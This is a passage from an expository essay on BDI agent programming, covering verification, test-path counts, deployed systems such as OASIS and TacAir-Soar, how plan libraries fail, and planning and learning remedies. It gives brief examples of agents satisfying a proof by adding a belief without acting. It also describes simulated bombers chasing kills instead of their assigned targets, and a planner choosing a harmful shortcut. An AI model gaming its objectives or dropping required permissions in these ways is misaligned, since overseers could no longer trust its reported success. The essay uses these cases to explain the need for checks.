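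Engineers can include more of the world in a proof by modelling it. To check that the aircraft always stayed at least 500 feet from an intruder, the 23-property study added positions, speeds and headings. The two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet in this model, but came within 820 feet in a detailed flight simulator. The figures differed partly because the modelled aircraft changed direction instantly. Giving it a realistic rate of turn reduced the model's figure to 929 feet. The aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart at every sensor range checked, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. However, the original error of 309 feet was nearly as large as the simulated aircraft's safety margin of 320 feet. The more detailed proof also covered fewer situations, because its model contained only one intruder, flying head-on at a constant height.

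A proof that an agent will believe it has succeeded needs the same caution. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because AJPF can check the code that will run in operation. Its example property is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A plan that added this belief without moving the robot would satisfy the property, just as a cat program could achieve its goal by deleting `hungry`. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses AJPF for a narrower task, checking a BDI agent that acts only as a robot's safety function. The method's record suggests that it is best suited to small agents with limited jobs.

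### Counting the paths

Where proof is impractical, engineers have to test. Winikoff and Cranefield estimated how many tests a BDI agent would need by counting the paths through its goal-plan tree. A path is one complete sequence of actions, including any that fail.

They start with a regular tree in which every goal has *j* plans, every plan above the bottom layer has *k* subgoals, and there are *d* layers of goals. If no action ever fails, the count builds up from the bottom:

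1. The agent can achieve a bottom goal in *j* ways, one for each plan.
2. A plan in the next layer up needs all *k* of its subgoals, so the agent can complete it in *j*ᵏ ways.
3. The goal above has *j* such plans to choose from, which makes *j* × *j*ᵏ ways.

Each further layer raises the count to the power *k* and multiplies it by *j*. For *k* greater than 1, the number of successful paths is therefore

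j^(1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1)) = j^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1))

An agent with two plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three layers has 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to succeed.

Retrying after a failure adds many more paths. If a goal has two plans, one consisting of action *a* and the other of action *b*, the agent has two successful paths without retrying. With retrying it has four, because *a* may fail before *b* succeeds, or *b* may fail before *a* succeeds. It also has two failing paths, because both actions may fail in either order.

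Suppose a larger goal has two plans, each made up of an action, a subgoal like the one just described and another action. Each plan can succeed in four ways, one for each way of achieving the subgoal. It can fail in seven: the first action fails (one way), the subgoal fails (two ways), or the last action fails after the subgoal has succeeded (four ways). The agent can succeed with the first plan it tries in 2 × 4 = 8 ways, or fail with one plan and succeed with the other in 2 × 7 × 4 = 56 ways. That makes 64 successful paths, compared with four if it never retried. It can fail with both plans in 2 × 7 × 7 = 98 ways. When Winikoff and Cranefield ran both examples on the commercial platform JACK, it produced exactly the predicted paths.

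The table gives their results for larger trees. The last column shows the maximum number of paths through a loop-free procedural program with as many statements as the agent has actions.

| Plans per goal, subgoals per plan, layers | Actions in the tree | Successful paths without retrying | Successful paths with retrying | Most paths in a procedural program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 62 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 6.97 × 10⁹ |
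| 3, 3, 3 | 363 | 1,594,323 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 5.39 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 2, 3, 4 | 776 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹²³ |
| 3, 4, 3 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 5.23 × 10⁹⁹ |

The comparison overstates how many paths a typical procedural program has, because it uses the maximum and few programs come close to it. Among the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, the largest number of paths is 12 and the average is about 4.4.

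Many of the agent's paths involve an implausible number of failures, but leaving those out doesn't help much. In the second tree, about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths remain even if at most 10 per cent of the actions in a run may fail.

Real agents also have less regular trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield analysed a business-process system at the carmaker Daimler, using a published diagram with 57 goals. It had 294,912 successful paths without retrying and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with it, depending on whether they assumed one action or four in each of the lowest plans. They consider these figures underestimates, since the real plans contained further decisions. The system's developers had reported that it was a major challenge to find context conditions that worked in all their test scenarios.

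### How many tests are enough?

Testing every path is a very strict standard that software engineers often regard as impractical. Winikoff and Cranefield reply that the usual objection concerns loops, which can create infinitely many paths, and that their trees have no loops. They also argue that an agent's history matters, because a plan that works when tried first may fail after another plan has changed the situation.

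*How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) applied a much weaker standard, "all edges", which requires the tests to take every branch in the program at least once, but not every combination of branches. Under this standard, the four trees in the table needed between 78 and 4,767 tests. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) gives higher figures, but they are still small enough to be practical. It also compares the agents with procedural programs that can handle errors, because BDI agents handle errors too, by retrying.

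| Actions or statements | Tests for the BDI agent | Most tests for a procedural program | Most tests if 1 per cent of its statements handle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 363 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

By the all-edges standard, BDI agents are harder to test than procedural programs without error handling, and harder than those with it in three of the four cases. Retrying no longer makes much difference to how hard the agents are to test. However, Winikoff stresses that software engineers generally treat covering all edges as a minimum.

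The agent going home shows what this minimum can miss. In one test, the agent could cycle home from the office on a dry day. In another, it could start there with a flat tyre, so that cycling fails. Together these tests cover both branches of `cycle_home`, but neither reveals that an agent stranded at the bus stop will choose the bicycle plan although its bicycle is still at the office. Finding that mistake requires a test in which the train and bus plans fail first and the rain then stops.

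On the other hand, many of the trillions of paths probably differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the order in which two unrelated plans failed. A sensible number of tests presumably lies between the two standards, but we can't tell from either count how many tests would find most of the faults. Even covering every path wouldn't guarantee correct behaviour, because the same path can run with different data and a successful run can still do the wrong thing.

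Winikoff and Cranefield considered model checking a promising supplement to testing, because a proof about a subgoal covers every situation in which the agent might pursue it, whereas tests cover only some. But they judged in 2014 that such methods could not yet handle agents of industrial size. Until then, they advised adding safeguards around agents that do dangerous work, much as airlines use a co-pilot because no examination can guarantee how a pilot will behave.

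A readable goal therefore doesn't make an agent's behaviour easy to foresee. All six trillion successful paths through the smallest tree in the table have the same top-level goal. Someone who knew that goal and the whole plan library still couldn't predict the agent's actions without knowing which plans it would select and which actions would fail. A narrow question, such as whether a vehicle will ever change lane without believing it has permission, is more realistic, and a model checker can answer it if the agent is small enough.

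## How did hand-written plan libraries fare in deployed systems?

Agents using hand-written plans and rules got through an airport trial and several large military exercises. The plans and rules took years to write, and the agents could still do the wrong thing in situations nobody had planned for. Most of the evidence comes from people who built or sold the systems and so had an interest in reporting success, although some of them also described failures in useful detail.

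### OASIS at Sydney airport

At Sydney airport, a controller called the Flow Director decided the landing order of arriving aircraft, then asked pilots to change speed, change route or circle. In good weather the airport could land 60 aircraft an hour, but some runway combinations allowed only 12. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes a program that advised this controller. Each aircraft had its own agent, and five more agents did the shared work, such as choosing the landing order and modelling the wind.

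In one worked example, three aircraft are due at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03, but the runway needs three minutes between landings. OASIS brings the first aircraft forward to 01:00 and moves the others to 01:03 and 01:06, for a total delay of four minutes. Leaving the first at 01:01 would have made the total six. The second aircraft must now arrive a minute later, so its agent offers the Flow Director a choice between a longer route and a descent at 280 knots instead of 300. The Flow Director picks the slower descent. When the aircraft passes a radio beacon a minute later than predicted, its agent changes the recommended speed back to 300 knots, and the aircraft still lands at 01:03.

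By August 1992, after two and a half years of development, OASIS could handle a simulated peak of 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. Later trials used live radar data and ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once. According to *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, a promotional description from the mid-1990s, the prototype completed its operational tests in April 1995. By then the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute was developing HORIZON, a commercial version for any airport, and expected to release it in late 1997. The description does not mention any installation, so the firm evidence about OASIS extends only to a successful trial.

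Conventional programs were already further along in deployment than OASIS. Frankfurt airport had used COMPAS, written in FORTRAN and C, since 1989, and Orly airport near Paris used MAESTRO, written in Ada. Ljungberg and Lucas point out that both programs handled only one runway and that COMPAS did not monitor aircraft once it had set the landing order. OASIS did more of the Flow Director's job, but an airport could get a useful landing order without a BDI program.

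OASIS also left the final decision to a person, the Flow Director, who chose among its suggestions and could ignore them all. A gap in the plan library therefore did not necessarily lead to a mistake in directing aircraft.

### Shuttle faults and air-combat tactics

Engineers also used PRS, the forerunner of most BDI programs, to diagnose faults in the space shuttle's reaction control system, the small thrusters that turn the spacecraft. Rao and Georgeff list shuttle diagnosis and telecommunications network management among the large applications of PRS and its successor dMARS, but they report no results for the shuttle work. It is therefore evidence that engineers thought plans suited the job, but we can't tell from it how the plans coped with unexpected faults.

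In the air-combat simulator, replacing FORTRAN rules with plans cut the time needed to change tactics from two months to less than a day, which is the best-known figure in the field. It covers only the time taken to change a tactic after deciding what the new one should be, not the time spent finding out how pilots fight. It also doesn't show how often the new tactic was right first time.

### TacAir-Soar at war

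TacAir-Soar, a simulated pilot built in Soar, used hand-written rules and operators instead of a plan library. *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* (Jones and Laird, 1997) gives its size as over 4,500 rules implementing more than 400 operators, and it later grew to more than 5,200 rules. Its largest test was the 1997 training exercise Synthetic Theater of War. *Automated intelligent pilots for combat flight simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise for 48 hours without a break.

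Military experts evaluated the system by watching the aircraft manoeuvre and fire weapons and listening to the radio messages. They did not see the program's reasoning, and they judged the behaviour correct if it fitted a plan that a human expert might plausibly follow. This is a sensible way to test whether a simulated pilot is good enough to train against, but it is a weak test of the rules, because a wrong rule can produce plausible flying until a situation exposes it.

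*Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, describes a smaller exercise, RoadRunner, in July 1998. Nielsen was president of Soar Technology, a company founded to bring the system into military use, and his co-authors had worked on the programme for a contractor and the Air Force. TacAir-Soar flew over 200 sorties in five days alongside human pilots in simulators. During the first two days, the agents shot down more aircraft than the trainees did, but they were too busy chasing enemy aircraft to attack the airfields and air defences they had been assigned. The trainees' escort flying improved during the week, and by the end the agents almost always reached their targets.

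Nielsen and colleagues judge that the first two days showed the program's flexibility but were a problem for the mission. Both judgements are fair, because fighting off an attacker is usually a good reason to interrupt a bombing run, but somebody has to decide how much interruption is acceptable on a particular mission.

### What the companies reported

In *Making a Strong Business Case for Multiagent Technology*, Benfield, Hendrickson and Galanti (2006) reported that BDI technology had raised developers' productivity by an average of 350 per cent across a range of business applications. They worked for Agentis Software, which sold such technology. Even if accurate, the figure measures how quickly developers built the applications, not how reliably the applications handled unusual conditions once deployed.

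In *Crossing the Agent Technology Chasm*, Munroe, Miller and colleagues (2006) found that companies had deployed agents in only a small number of industries, for narrow purposes, even though the selection of cases probably favours projects that went well. They were academics, but they worked from case studies developed with the companies that had built the systems.

One case described by Munroe and colleagues used JACK, the commercial BDI platform. Its maker, Agent Oriented Software, began a project for the UK Ministry of Defence in 2003 to simulate how tiredness, caffeine and other influences change soldiers' decisions. The demonstration, in which six helicopters attacked a ground target, showed the intended effects, but people had a fair amount of difficulty writing accurate tactics and working out why the system as a whole behaved as it did. Munroe and colleagues attribute the difficulty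 in explaining the system's behaviour to the complexity of the agents' inferences and of their interactions with one another. The developers also had to deal with a combinatorial explosion of possible battle outcomes, as one would expect from the path counts for goal-plan trees. The ministry paid for another two years of work, partly to make the system easier to use.

### Getting know-how out of experts

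The slow part of building these systems was finding out what experts do and turning it into plans or rules that work together, which researchers call the knowledge-engineering bottleneck. Developers have to interview the experts, write what they said in the agent's language, and then check each context condition against the situations that might arise.

In the JACK project, the military experts had little time for discussions, and they neither understood agents well nor had much interest in them. Their knowledge was also hard to turn into rules. The developers still relied on subject-matter experts to keep the simulation realistic, because few earlier experiments had examined how people behave in harsh conditions.

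Experts and manuals also tend to describe how people are supposed to work. Munroe and colleagues criticise older battlefield simulators for encoding prescribed tactics instead of the ones people actually use. TacAir-Soar's radio messages had this problem because they followed fixed templates. The US military trains pilots to use similar standard phrases, but Jones and Laird say no human sticks to them in real combat. The 1997 version of TacAir-Soar could therefore talk to other agents but broke down when it talked to people.

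A rule can be missed even when everyone cooperates, as happened when the company Eurobios simulated a cardboard-box factory. The simulation used if-then rules based on what the staff did. It was not a BDI program, but it had the same interviewing problem. The simulated stock levels did not match those in the real warehouse because the plant managers had an arrangement with one customer to move delivery dates during busy periods. Top management didn't know about the arrangement, and the modellers had left it out. They could find the error because they had real stock figures to compare with, but an engineer writing plans for a rare emergency usually has no comparable data.

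The available figures for effort are rough. The box-factory model took six months of exploratory work and then three months of building. OASIS had taken two and a half years by the time it could handle simulated peak traffic, and TacAir-Soar had been under development for about five years when it flew in the 1997 exercise. None of them separates time spent on interviews from time spent on programming, so they show the scale of the work but not how much of it was due to the bottleneck.

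Programmers also found the plans hard to write. Winikoff, Padgham and Harland (2001), in *Simplifying the Development of Intelligent Agents*, report that a typical developer or final-year student struggled to build good BDI systems. The main problem was that students wrote one large plan to handle every contingency, so when it failed, the interpreter had no other plan to switch to. They ran workshops with JACK's maker and were proposing a simpler set of concepts, so Winikoff and his colleagues had some reason to stress the difficulty. Their diagnosis is specific enough to be believable, though, and it fits the trouble that Daimler's developers had with context conditions.

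TacAir-Soar's developers linked rules to the documents, military doctrine and interviews that supported them, so a reviewer could trace a rule to its source. Explanations drawn from a BDI agent's goals and plans could not provide that information. The experts who reviewed TacAir-Soar still wanted a better view of what went into its decisions, and the developers added a display of how each agent understood its situation.

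### How a plan library breaks

Brittleness is abrupt failure in a situation the designers did not foresee. It comes about in several ways, and they differ in how easily anyone would notice. The parcel robot can illustrate most of them. Suppose it has these two plans for delivering a parcel P to a room:

```
+!deliver(P, Room) : lift_working
    <- take_lift(Room); put_down(P).

+!deliver(P, Room) : light(P)
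    <- climb_stairs(Room); put_down(P).
```

If the lift breaks down while the robot is holding a heavy parcel, neither context condition holds. The robot then has no applicable plan, so the goal fails even if there is a goods lift nearby.

When the trigger is a new belief instead of a goal, no goal fails if no plan matches it. On platforms that discard unmatched events, if the robot detects smoke and no plan begins with `+smoke`, it carries on delivering parcels.

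OASIS had a plan that could have been skipped in this way. When an aircraft reached a checkpoint, the plan compared the actual time with the predicted one. Its context condition required the belief base to contain a prediction for that checkpoint. Without one, the plan would not apply, and unless another plan covered the case, OASIS would not check whether the aircraft was on schedule.

The condition for applying a hand-written rule can be too broad or too narrow. One of TacAir-Soar's rules applied too broadly in a 1998 demonstration called COYOTE, in which an agent flew as wingman to a human pilot. The pilot's imprecise commands had sent the agent out of sight. When he told it to turn to heading 270, it asked him to authenticate himself and stayed on its existing course. The agent was following a procedure for checking unknown directives, which makes sense when an enemy might be on the radio,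 but here it delayed an order from the agent's own leader. The agent rejoined the pilot after he gave the right code.

The checkpoint plan in OASIS, as Ljungberg and Lucas print it, appears to respond only to late aircraft. It subtracts the predicted time from the actual time and makes a new plan for the aircraft if the result is greater than a limit. If the limit is one minute, an aircraft that is three minutes late scores 3, so OASIS replans. One that is three minutes early scores −3, so the plan ends successfully without doing anything, although an early aircraft can also upset a landing sequence. The printed version may be a simplification, and the running program may have ignored the minus sign. A reader could still miss the gap in the printed plan, even though it is short, clearly labelled and easy to read.

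Winikoff and colleagues describe an agent's beliefs as in effect a cache, a stored copy of what it perceived earlier, which goes out of date when the world changes and the agent doesn't look again. If the robot still believes that a broken lift is working, it will find out when it tries to use it, and it can then take a light parcel up the stairs. But if it believes that Dr Patel works in room 204, and she moved out last month, it takes her parcel to 204, every action succeeds, and the program records a delivery. More generally, Rao and Georgeff acknowledge in a footnote that programs rely on assumptions about how accurate sensors are and how fast things change, and that these assumptions sometimes fail in practice.

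**Two intentions that undo each other.** Suppose one engineer writes a delivery plan in which the robot opens a fire door, goes back for a trolley and pushes it through. Another engineer, thinking of safety, adds this:

```
+door_open : true
    <- close_door.
```

Each plan works when the engineers test it alone, but when both run, the first opens the door and the second closes it while the robot is fetching the trolley. The fault may not appear every time, because it depends on which intention the interpreter advances first. Winikoff and colleagues had modified their interpreter to reason about interference between goals, which they say most BDI systems did not do.

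In OASIS, the engineers dealt with one such conflict by hand. Flow Directors do not normally ask a pilot to lose time after asking the same pilot to speed up, so the part that planned each aircraft's path had to follow that custom. This works well for conflicts that an expert knows about and remembers to mention.

Retrying a goal with another plan can make matters worse, because a failed action may still have changed something. Suppose an office agent has three plans for buying printer toner, one for each supplier, and each plan places an order and waits for a confirmation by email. If the mail server is down, the first order goes through but no confirmation arrives, so the plan fails and the agent tries the second supplier and then the third. The goal fails, but three boxes of toner arrive. Winikoff and Cranefield's failure rates for retrying do not account for harm from the side effects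 of failed plans.

### Is it enough to add the missing plan?

Rao and Georgeff point out that engineers can begin with plans for the essential situations and add more specific ones as they debug the system. The interpreter finds plans by their triggers and conditions, so engineers can add a new plan without editing the old ones. This makes a plan library easier to extend than a long procedure, where every new case means reworking the branches around it.

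But an unedited plan can still behave differently once it has a new neighbour. Suppose an engineer deals with the broken lift by adding a third plan:

```
+!deliver(P, Room) : true
    <- ask_colleague_to_carry(P, Room).
```

If the interpreter takes the first applicable plan in the file, the new plan works as a sensible last resort only when it is at the bottom. At the top, it makes the robot ask for help with every parcel and use the two older plans only when nobody will help. The new plan is also easier to write than to check, because it adds combinations to test. For a goal whose plans each have one action and always apply, going from two plans to three raises the number of successful paths from 4 to 15.

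A further defence of plan libraries is that a missing plan fails visibly, so engineers will soon learn what to add. This is true of a goal that has no applicable plan. It is much less true of the other faults:

| Fault | What the program registers | How a person might find out |
|---|---|---|
| No plan for a goal | The goal fails | From the log, immediately |
| No plan for a new belief | Often nothing | By noticing that the agent ignored something important |
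| Condition too broad | A plan running normally | By knowing that this plan was wrong here |
| Condition too narrow | Another plan running, or a failed goal | From the log only if no other plan applied |
| Stale belief | A failed action, or an apparent success | From the log only if an action depended on the belief being true |
| Conflicting intentions | A failed step, or a series of successful actions that cancel out | By reading both intentions together |
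| Harmful retry | Some failed plans, then success or failure | By checking what the failed plans left behind |

Retrying also hides faults. If an engineer misspells the first condition as `lift_workng`, the lift plan never applies, because the belief base will never contain that belief. The robot carries light parcels up the stairs and delivers them a little late, and the log shows no failures. The mistake is discovered only when somebody sends a heavy parcel or wonders why the robot never uses the lift. Adding alternative plans to a library keeps the agent working in more situations, but it also makes broken plans harder to notice.

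The bombers that chased fighters at RoadRunner are an example of the less visible kind. Shooting down an attacker counts as a success under the air combat rules, and a tally of kills would have put the agents ahead of the trainees. The people running the exercise noticed the problem because they also watched whether the bombs reached the airfield.

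## Could planning or learning fill the gaps in a plan library?

Planning and learning can each fill some of the gaps in a plan library, but people still have to describe much of the agent's world by hand. Planning lets an agent build plans that aren't in the library, as long as someone has described its actions accurately. Learning helps an agent choose better among the plans it already has.

BDI researchers were discussing both planning and learning by 1998. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, presents the positions from a panel held that year on where the model should go next. The panel discussed the criticism that the basic model seemed unsuited to systems that must learn and adapt.

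Georgeff argued that an agent short of time should store general-purpose plans for the same reason that it keeps its intentions. Pollack saw no evidence that the BDI model made agents inherently bad at learning. She wanted more work on means-end reasoning that considers the plans an agent already has. Tambe, who spoke for the Soar researchers, noted that Soar could learn by chunking and that BDI systems appeared to have nothing similar.

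These positions are fairly compatible. Georgeff's argument is a good reason to use a stored plan when one applies, but it doesn't imply that an agent should give up when none does.

### Building a plan that nobody wrote

The parcel robot gave up when the lift was broken and the parcel was too heavy for the stairs, even though there was a goods lift nearby. A planner could have found the goods lift if it had a description of the current situation, a description of the goal and a description of each action. In STRIPS, a long-established notation, an action has a precondition, a list of facts it makes false and a list of facts it makes true:

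```
ride_goods_lift(From, To)
    precondition: at(From), lift_stop(From), lift_stop(To)
    delete:       at(From)
    add:          at(To)
```

A simple planner searches forward from the current situation:

1. Find every action whose precondition holds.
2. Pick one and work out the resulting situation from its two lists.
3. If the goal now holds, return the actions chosen so far. Otherwise, repeat from the new situation.
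4. At a dead end, or in a situation it has already visited, go back and try a different action.

Suppose the robot is in the lobby and its goal is for parcel 12 to be in room 204. The planner might first consider putting the parcel down, which would leave it in the lobby. It might then consider going to the loading bay, where the goods lift stops. From there it finds a complete plan: go to the loading bay, ride the goods lift to the second floor, go to room 204 and put the parcel down.

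Searching for a plan can take a long time. If ten actions are possible at every point, there are 10,000 sequences of four actions and 100 million sequences of eight. Modern planners avoid examining most of them, but computing time is the main reason BDI languages lacked planners for so long.

Some systems therefore plan only as a last resort. In AgentSpeak(PL), which Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck introduced in 2007, the programmer puts a fallback plan at the end of the library. If the ordinary plans for a goal have all failed, the fallback calls a planner, which treats the agent's existing plans as actions. Each plan's context condition serves as its precondition, and the programmer has to specify the plan's expected effects. The planner's output becomes the body of a new plan. A later version also works out a context condition for the new plan and stores the plan in the library, so the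 agent need not search for it again.

This only works for declarative goals, because a procedural goal gives the planner no condition to aim for.

*A Multi-Robot Architecture for Continuous Planning and Execution using BDI Agents* (Silva, Santos and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to teams of healthcare robots. The robots use their own BDI plans to handle failures they recognise and report other failures to a coordinator. The coordinator requests a new plan from a planner, translates it into Jason and restarts the mission from the beginning. In the tests, the success rate stayed the same however often failures occurred. But an engineer has to describe the domain to the planner before the mission starts. If the planner finds no solution, Silva and colleagues suggest attaching a different planner or a different model of the problem, which somebody would also have to supply.

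### What the action descriptions have to get right

A planner moves much of the hand-written knowledge from the plans to the descriptions of actions. If nobody has described the goods lift, the planner can't use it. If the description omits that the lift needs a key card, the planner will produce a sensible-looking plan that fails at the lift door.

With a planner, developers may have less to write, since one description of the goods lift can serve deliveries, collections and trips to the charger. But a mistake in that description affects every plan that uses the lift.

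Ordinary descriptions also give each action a single expected outcome. An engineer can instead use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible outcome and a numerical reward for taking each action in each situation. A planner can use this model to compute which action has the highest expected long-run reward in each situation. But somebody has to estimate the probabilities, and the goal becomes harder to read. A reader finds a table of rewards instead of a statement like "parcel 12 is in room 204", and has to infer what the rewards are meant to encourage.

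### Looking ahead through existing plans

An agent can also get stuck even when its library contains every plan it needs, if it chooses one that leads to a dead end. Looking ahead can prevent this without requiring new plans.

Suppose an agent has £500 to arrange a holiday and must book a flight, then a transfer to the hotel, then the hotel. Its library has two plans for the flight. One is to buy a £100 ticket to a remote airport, where the only transfer is a £250 taxi. The other is to buy a £220 ticket to an airport near the hotel, where a shuttle costs £20. The hotel costs £200. Each plan applies if the agent can afford that one purchase, and the plan for the cheaper flight comes first in the file.

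| Step | Plain plan selection | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Start | £500 | £500 |
| Flight | remote airport, £400 left | nearby airport, £280 left |
| Transfer | taxi, £150 left | shuttle, £260 left |
| Hotel | can't afford it | booked, £60 left |

The plain agent ends up with a flight and a taxi but nowhere to stay. Retrying doesn't help, because the flight subgoal has already succeeded, so the interpreter won't return to it. Even if it did, £150 would not buy the other ticket.

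In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sardina and Padgham describe CANPLAN2, a language in which a programmer can prevent this by writing Plan(*P*), where *P* is the three bookings. The agent then takes a step of *P* only if it can find a way to complete the rest. It searches by breaking goals into subgoals using its stored plans, much as the interpreter does, but it simulates the actions instead of performing them. Here the search reaches the unaffordable hotel, goes back to the flight and finds the combination in the right-hand column. If the hotel cost £300, no combination would work, and the planning goal would fail before the agent spent anything.

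To look ahead, the agent needs to know the effects of its actions, including prices, and its plan can still fail if the shuttle fare rises after it has bought the ticket. Looking ahead is most useful when actions use up resources or can't be undone. It would not have stopped the office agent from ordering toner three times unless the agent had known in advance that the mail server was down.

White (2017) compared simulated agents that anticipated failures with agents that replanned after them, as they moved cargo through an area prone to floods and landslips. When a failure could do lasting damage, the agents that anticipated failures achieved more of their goals. As such damage became more likely, they also needed fewer calls to the planner per goal achieved.

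Some agents get stuck simply because they are committed to the wrong goal. In an example from Sardina and Padgham, a thirsty agent goes to a shop to buy a can of soda and finds it sold out, though the shop still has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst altogether. An agent whose soda goal has a success condition may wait in the shop indefinitely, because it keeps restarting that goal. In CANPLAN2, the agent restarts a goal only if doing so gives it something new to try. Otherwise it can drop the soda goal and buy the water. This requires a better commitment rule, but no planner.

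Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that, under this rule, if a plan for the soda goal always applies but never produces any soda, the agent may keep trying it.

### Learning when a plan works

Hand-written context conditions are often wrong even when the plans are good. In *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, Padgham and Singh observe that programmers commonly make conditions too strict so that the agent will choose the plan they prefer, which prevents it from using the other plans as back-ups. The paper proposes letting programmers state separately what makes a plan more or less desirable in a given situation. This keeps the preference readable, but a person still has to know what it should be.

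Learning from experience could supply some of this knowledge. *Extending BDI plan selection to incorporate learning from experience* (2010) replaces each plan's true-or-false context condition with a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions. The agent records whether the plan succeeds in different situations, and a learning program uses these records to build the tree. For the parcel robot's stairs plan, a learned tree might look like this:

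```
parcel over 8 kg?
    yes: succeeds 10% of the time
    no:  stairs wet?
        yes: succeeds 55% of the time
        no:  succeeds 97% of the time
```

The agent then chooses among its plans partly at random, favouring those with higher estimates. It has to try unpromising plans occasionally, or it would never discover that an early run of failures was bad luck. If the estimates were 90 per cent for the lift plan and 30 per cent for the stairs plan, and the agent chose in proportion to them, it would take the stairs a quarter of the time. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when the agent is delivering real parcels.

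It is also hard to tell which plan caused a failure. If the holiday agent runs out of money because of the flight it chose, a simple learning program would count the failure against the whole holiday plan. The agent might then avoid a good plan because it had not yet learned to carry it out well. The 2010 experiments confirmed that naive learning fails in some circumstances. The method therefore measures how far the agent should trust each tree. It also covers goals with parameters and plans that call themselves.

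The world may change after the agent learns about it, for instance when somebody repairs the lift. *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*, by Singh, Sardina and colleagues, introduces a confidence measure that adjusts how much the agent relies on what it has learned, so that it can relearn as often as necessary. They designed the method to handle more complex plan libraries than earlier proposals could, and demonstrated it on an example controller for energy management. The method is therefore plausible for tasks that an agent repeats many times, but it would help much less in a rare emergency, where there are few past attempts to learn from.

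Some conditions should not be learned from success rates. In the vehicle platoon, the lane-changing plan required the leader's agreement. A vehicle could usually change lane without that agreement and without causing a problem, so a learned condition might well drop the requirement. A learned condition also depends on what the program counts as success. If it counts a plan as successful whenever the last step succeeds, the agent whose `go_home` plan leads to the pub will learn that the plan works well, even though it doesn't get the agent home.

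### Learning what to believe instead of what to do

A program can also use learning only for the agent's beliefs, not its plans. *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which estimates from a smart building's sensor records whether a room was occupied and by how many people. A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, produces the estimate and a confidence score. A Jason agent accepts the estimate if the confidence is high. Otherwise it uses hand-written rules based on the sensor readings, or gives no answer. It also logs the plan it used, the time, the forest's confidence and the state of the sensors, so an investigator can check each decision.

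Deconto and colleagues trained the forest on 80 per cent of the data and tested the system on the rest, after erasing readings at random and simulating sensor failures. Over ten runs, the agent intervened about 210 times per run and was right in roughly three-quarters of those cases.

The improvement was smaller than this sounds, because the forest would have been right in some of the same cases. The published counts average about 100 errors per run for the forest and 52 for the agent's interventions. The agent roughly halved the forest's errors if they all fell among the cases where it intervened, and removed fewer if some fell elsewhere. The paper also reports how far the agent's correct answers exceed the forest's errors, but the arithmetic is wrong. In the first run, 199 minus 133 is 66, but the table gives 101.

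An investigator can see from the log that the agent accepted an estimate of three people because the forest's confidence was high, but not why the forest produced that estimate. If the forest produces a wrong estimate with high confidence, the agent doesn't use the hand-written rules. Still, learning can't change the agent's goals or plans in this design, and the log shows which decisions relied on the forest.

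### How the remedies fare on the three tests

Planning keeps goals readable as long as they remain conditions and not rewards. It also makes the agent's behavior depend more fully on those goals than a plan library does. If someone changed the hungry cat's success condition from food to water, a planner would look for a route to the water, but the cat's stored plans would still lead to the food.

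Planning does less well on completeness. A planner that returns the shortest plan it finds has a preference for short plans, even if nobody listed that preference. It may also use means that no engineer would have chosen. The parcel robot's library contained no plan for dropping parcels down the stairwell, and that omission protected the parcels. If the action descriptions allow the drop and don't mention breakage, a planner may treat the drop as a quick way to get a parcel to the basement. Some gaps in a plan library are therefore useful, and an engineer who adds a planner has to replace them with explicit restrictions.

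Looking ahead avoids most of this problem because the agent still uses only plans that people wrote. Its goals are as readable as before and direct its actions just as much. But to explain why it bought the more expensive flight, the agent would need a record of the combination it rejected, which an ordinary intention stack doesn't contain.

Learned context conditions leave the goals as readable as before, and changing a goal still changes which plans the agent considers. But they again reduce completeness, because the agent's choice among those plans now depends on success estimates that no one wrote. A person can read a decision tree with three branches, but may struggle with hundreds of larger ones that change as the agent works. A proof about the agent would also cover only the trees it had at the time, unless the proof covered every choice that learning might lead the agent to make.

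## Can language models write the plans that engineers used to write?

Language models can write plans that a BDI interpreter will run, and in small tests the better models' plans usually achieved the goal. An engineer first had to explain the agent's goals, beliefs and actions in English, and nothing checked whether a plan would achieve its goal before it ran.

Researchers have applied machine learning to planning more than to most other parts of the BDI design. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers and found that 81 used machine learning to represent beliefs, to plan, or both. They counted 62 papers on planning, including 51 on generating plans. Only three papers deal with filtering an agent's intentions, and none uses a model to generate the options the agent deliberates over.

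These counts are approximate. The survey's text gives 62 papers on planning and six on desires, while its tables list 58 and 15. The survey also includes many agents whose designers never mention BDI. Most of the plan generators produce ordinary text, and only a few produce plans in a strict format an interpreter could run. Of the 98 systems, 38 have public code, and 31 of those use language models.

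### A plan on request

One system that does produce runnable plans is an extension of the BDI language JaKtA. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, a 2025 conference paper, let an agent request a plan while it is running:

1. The program writes a prompt. It contains the goal, the agent's current beliefs, and the goals, beliefs and actions the agent knows about, with English descriptions. It also explains what a BDI agent is and what form a plan must take.
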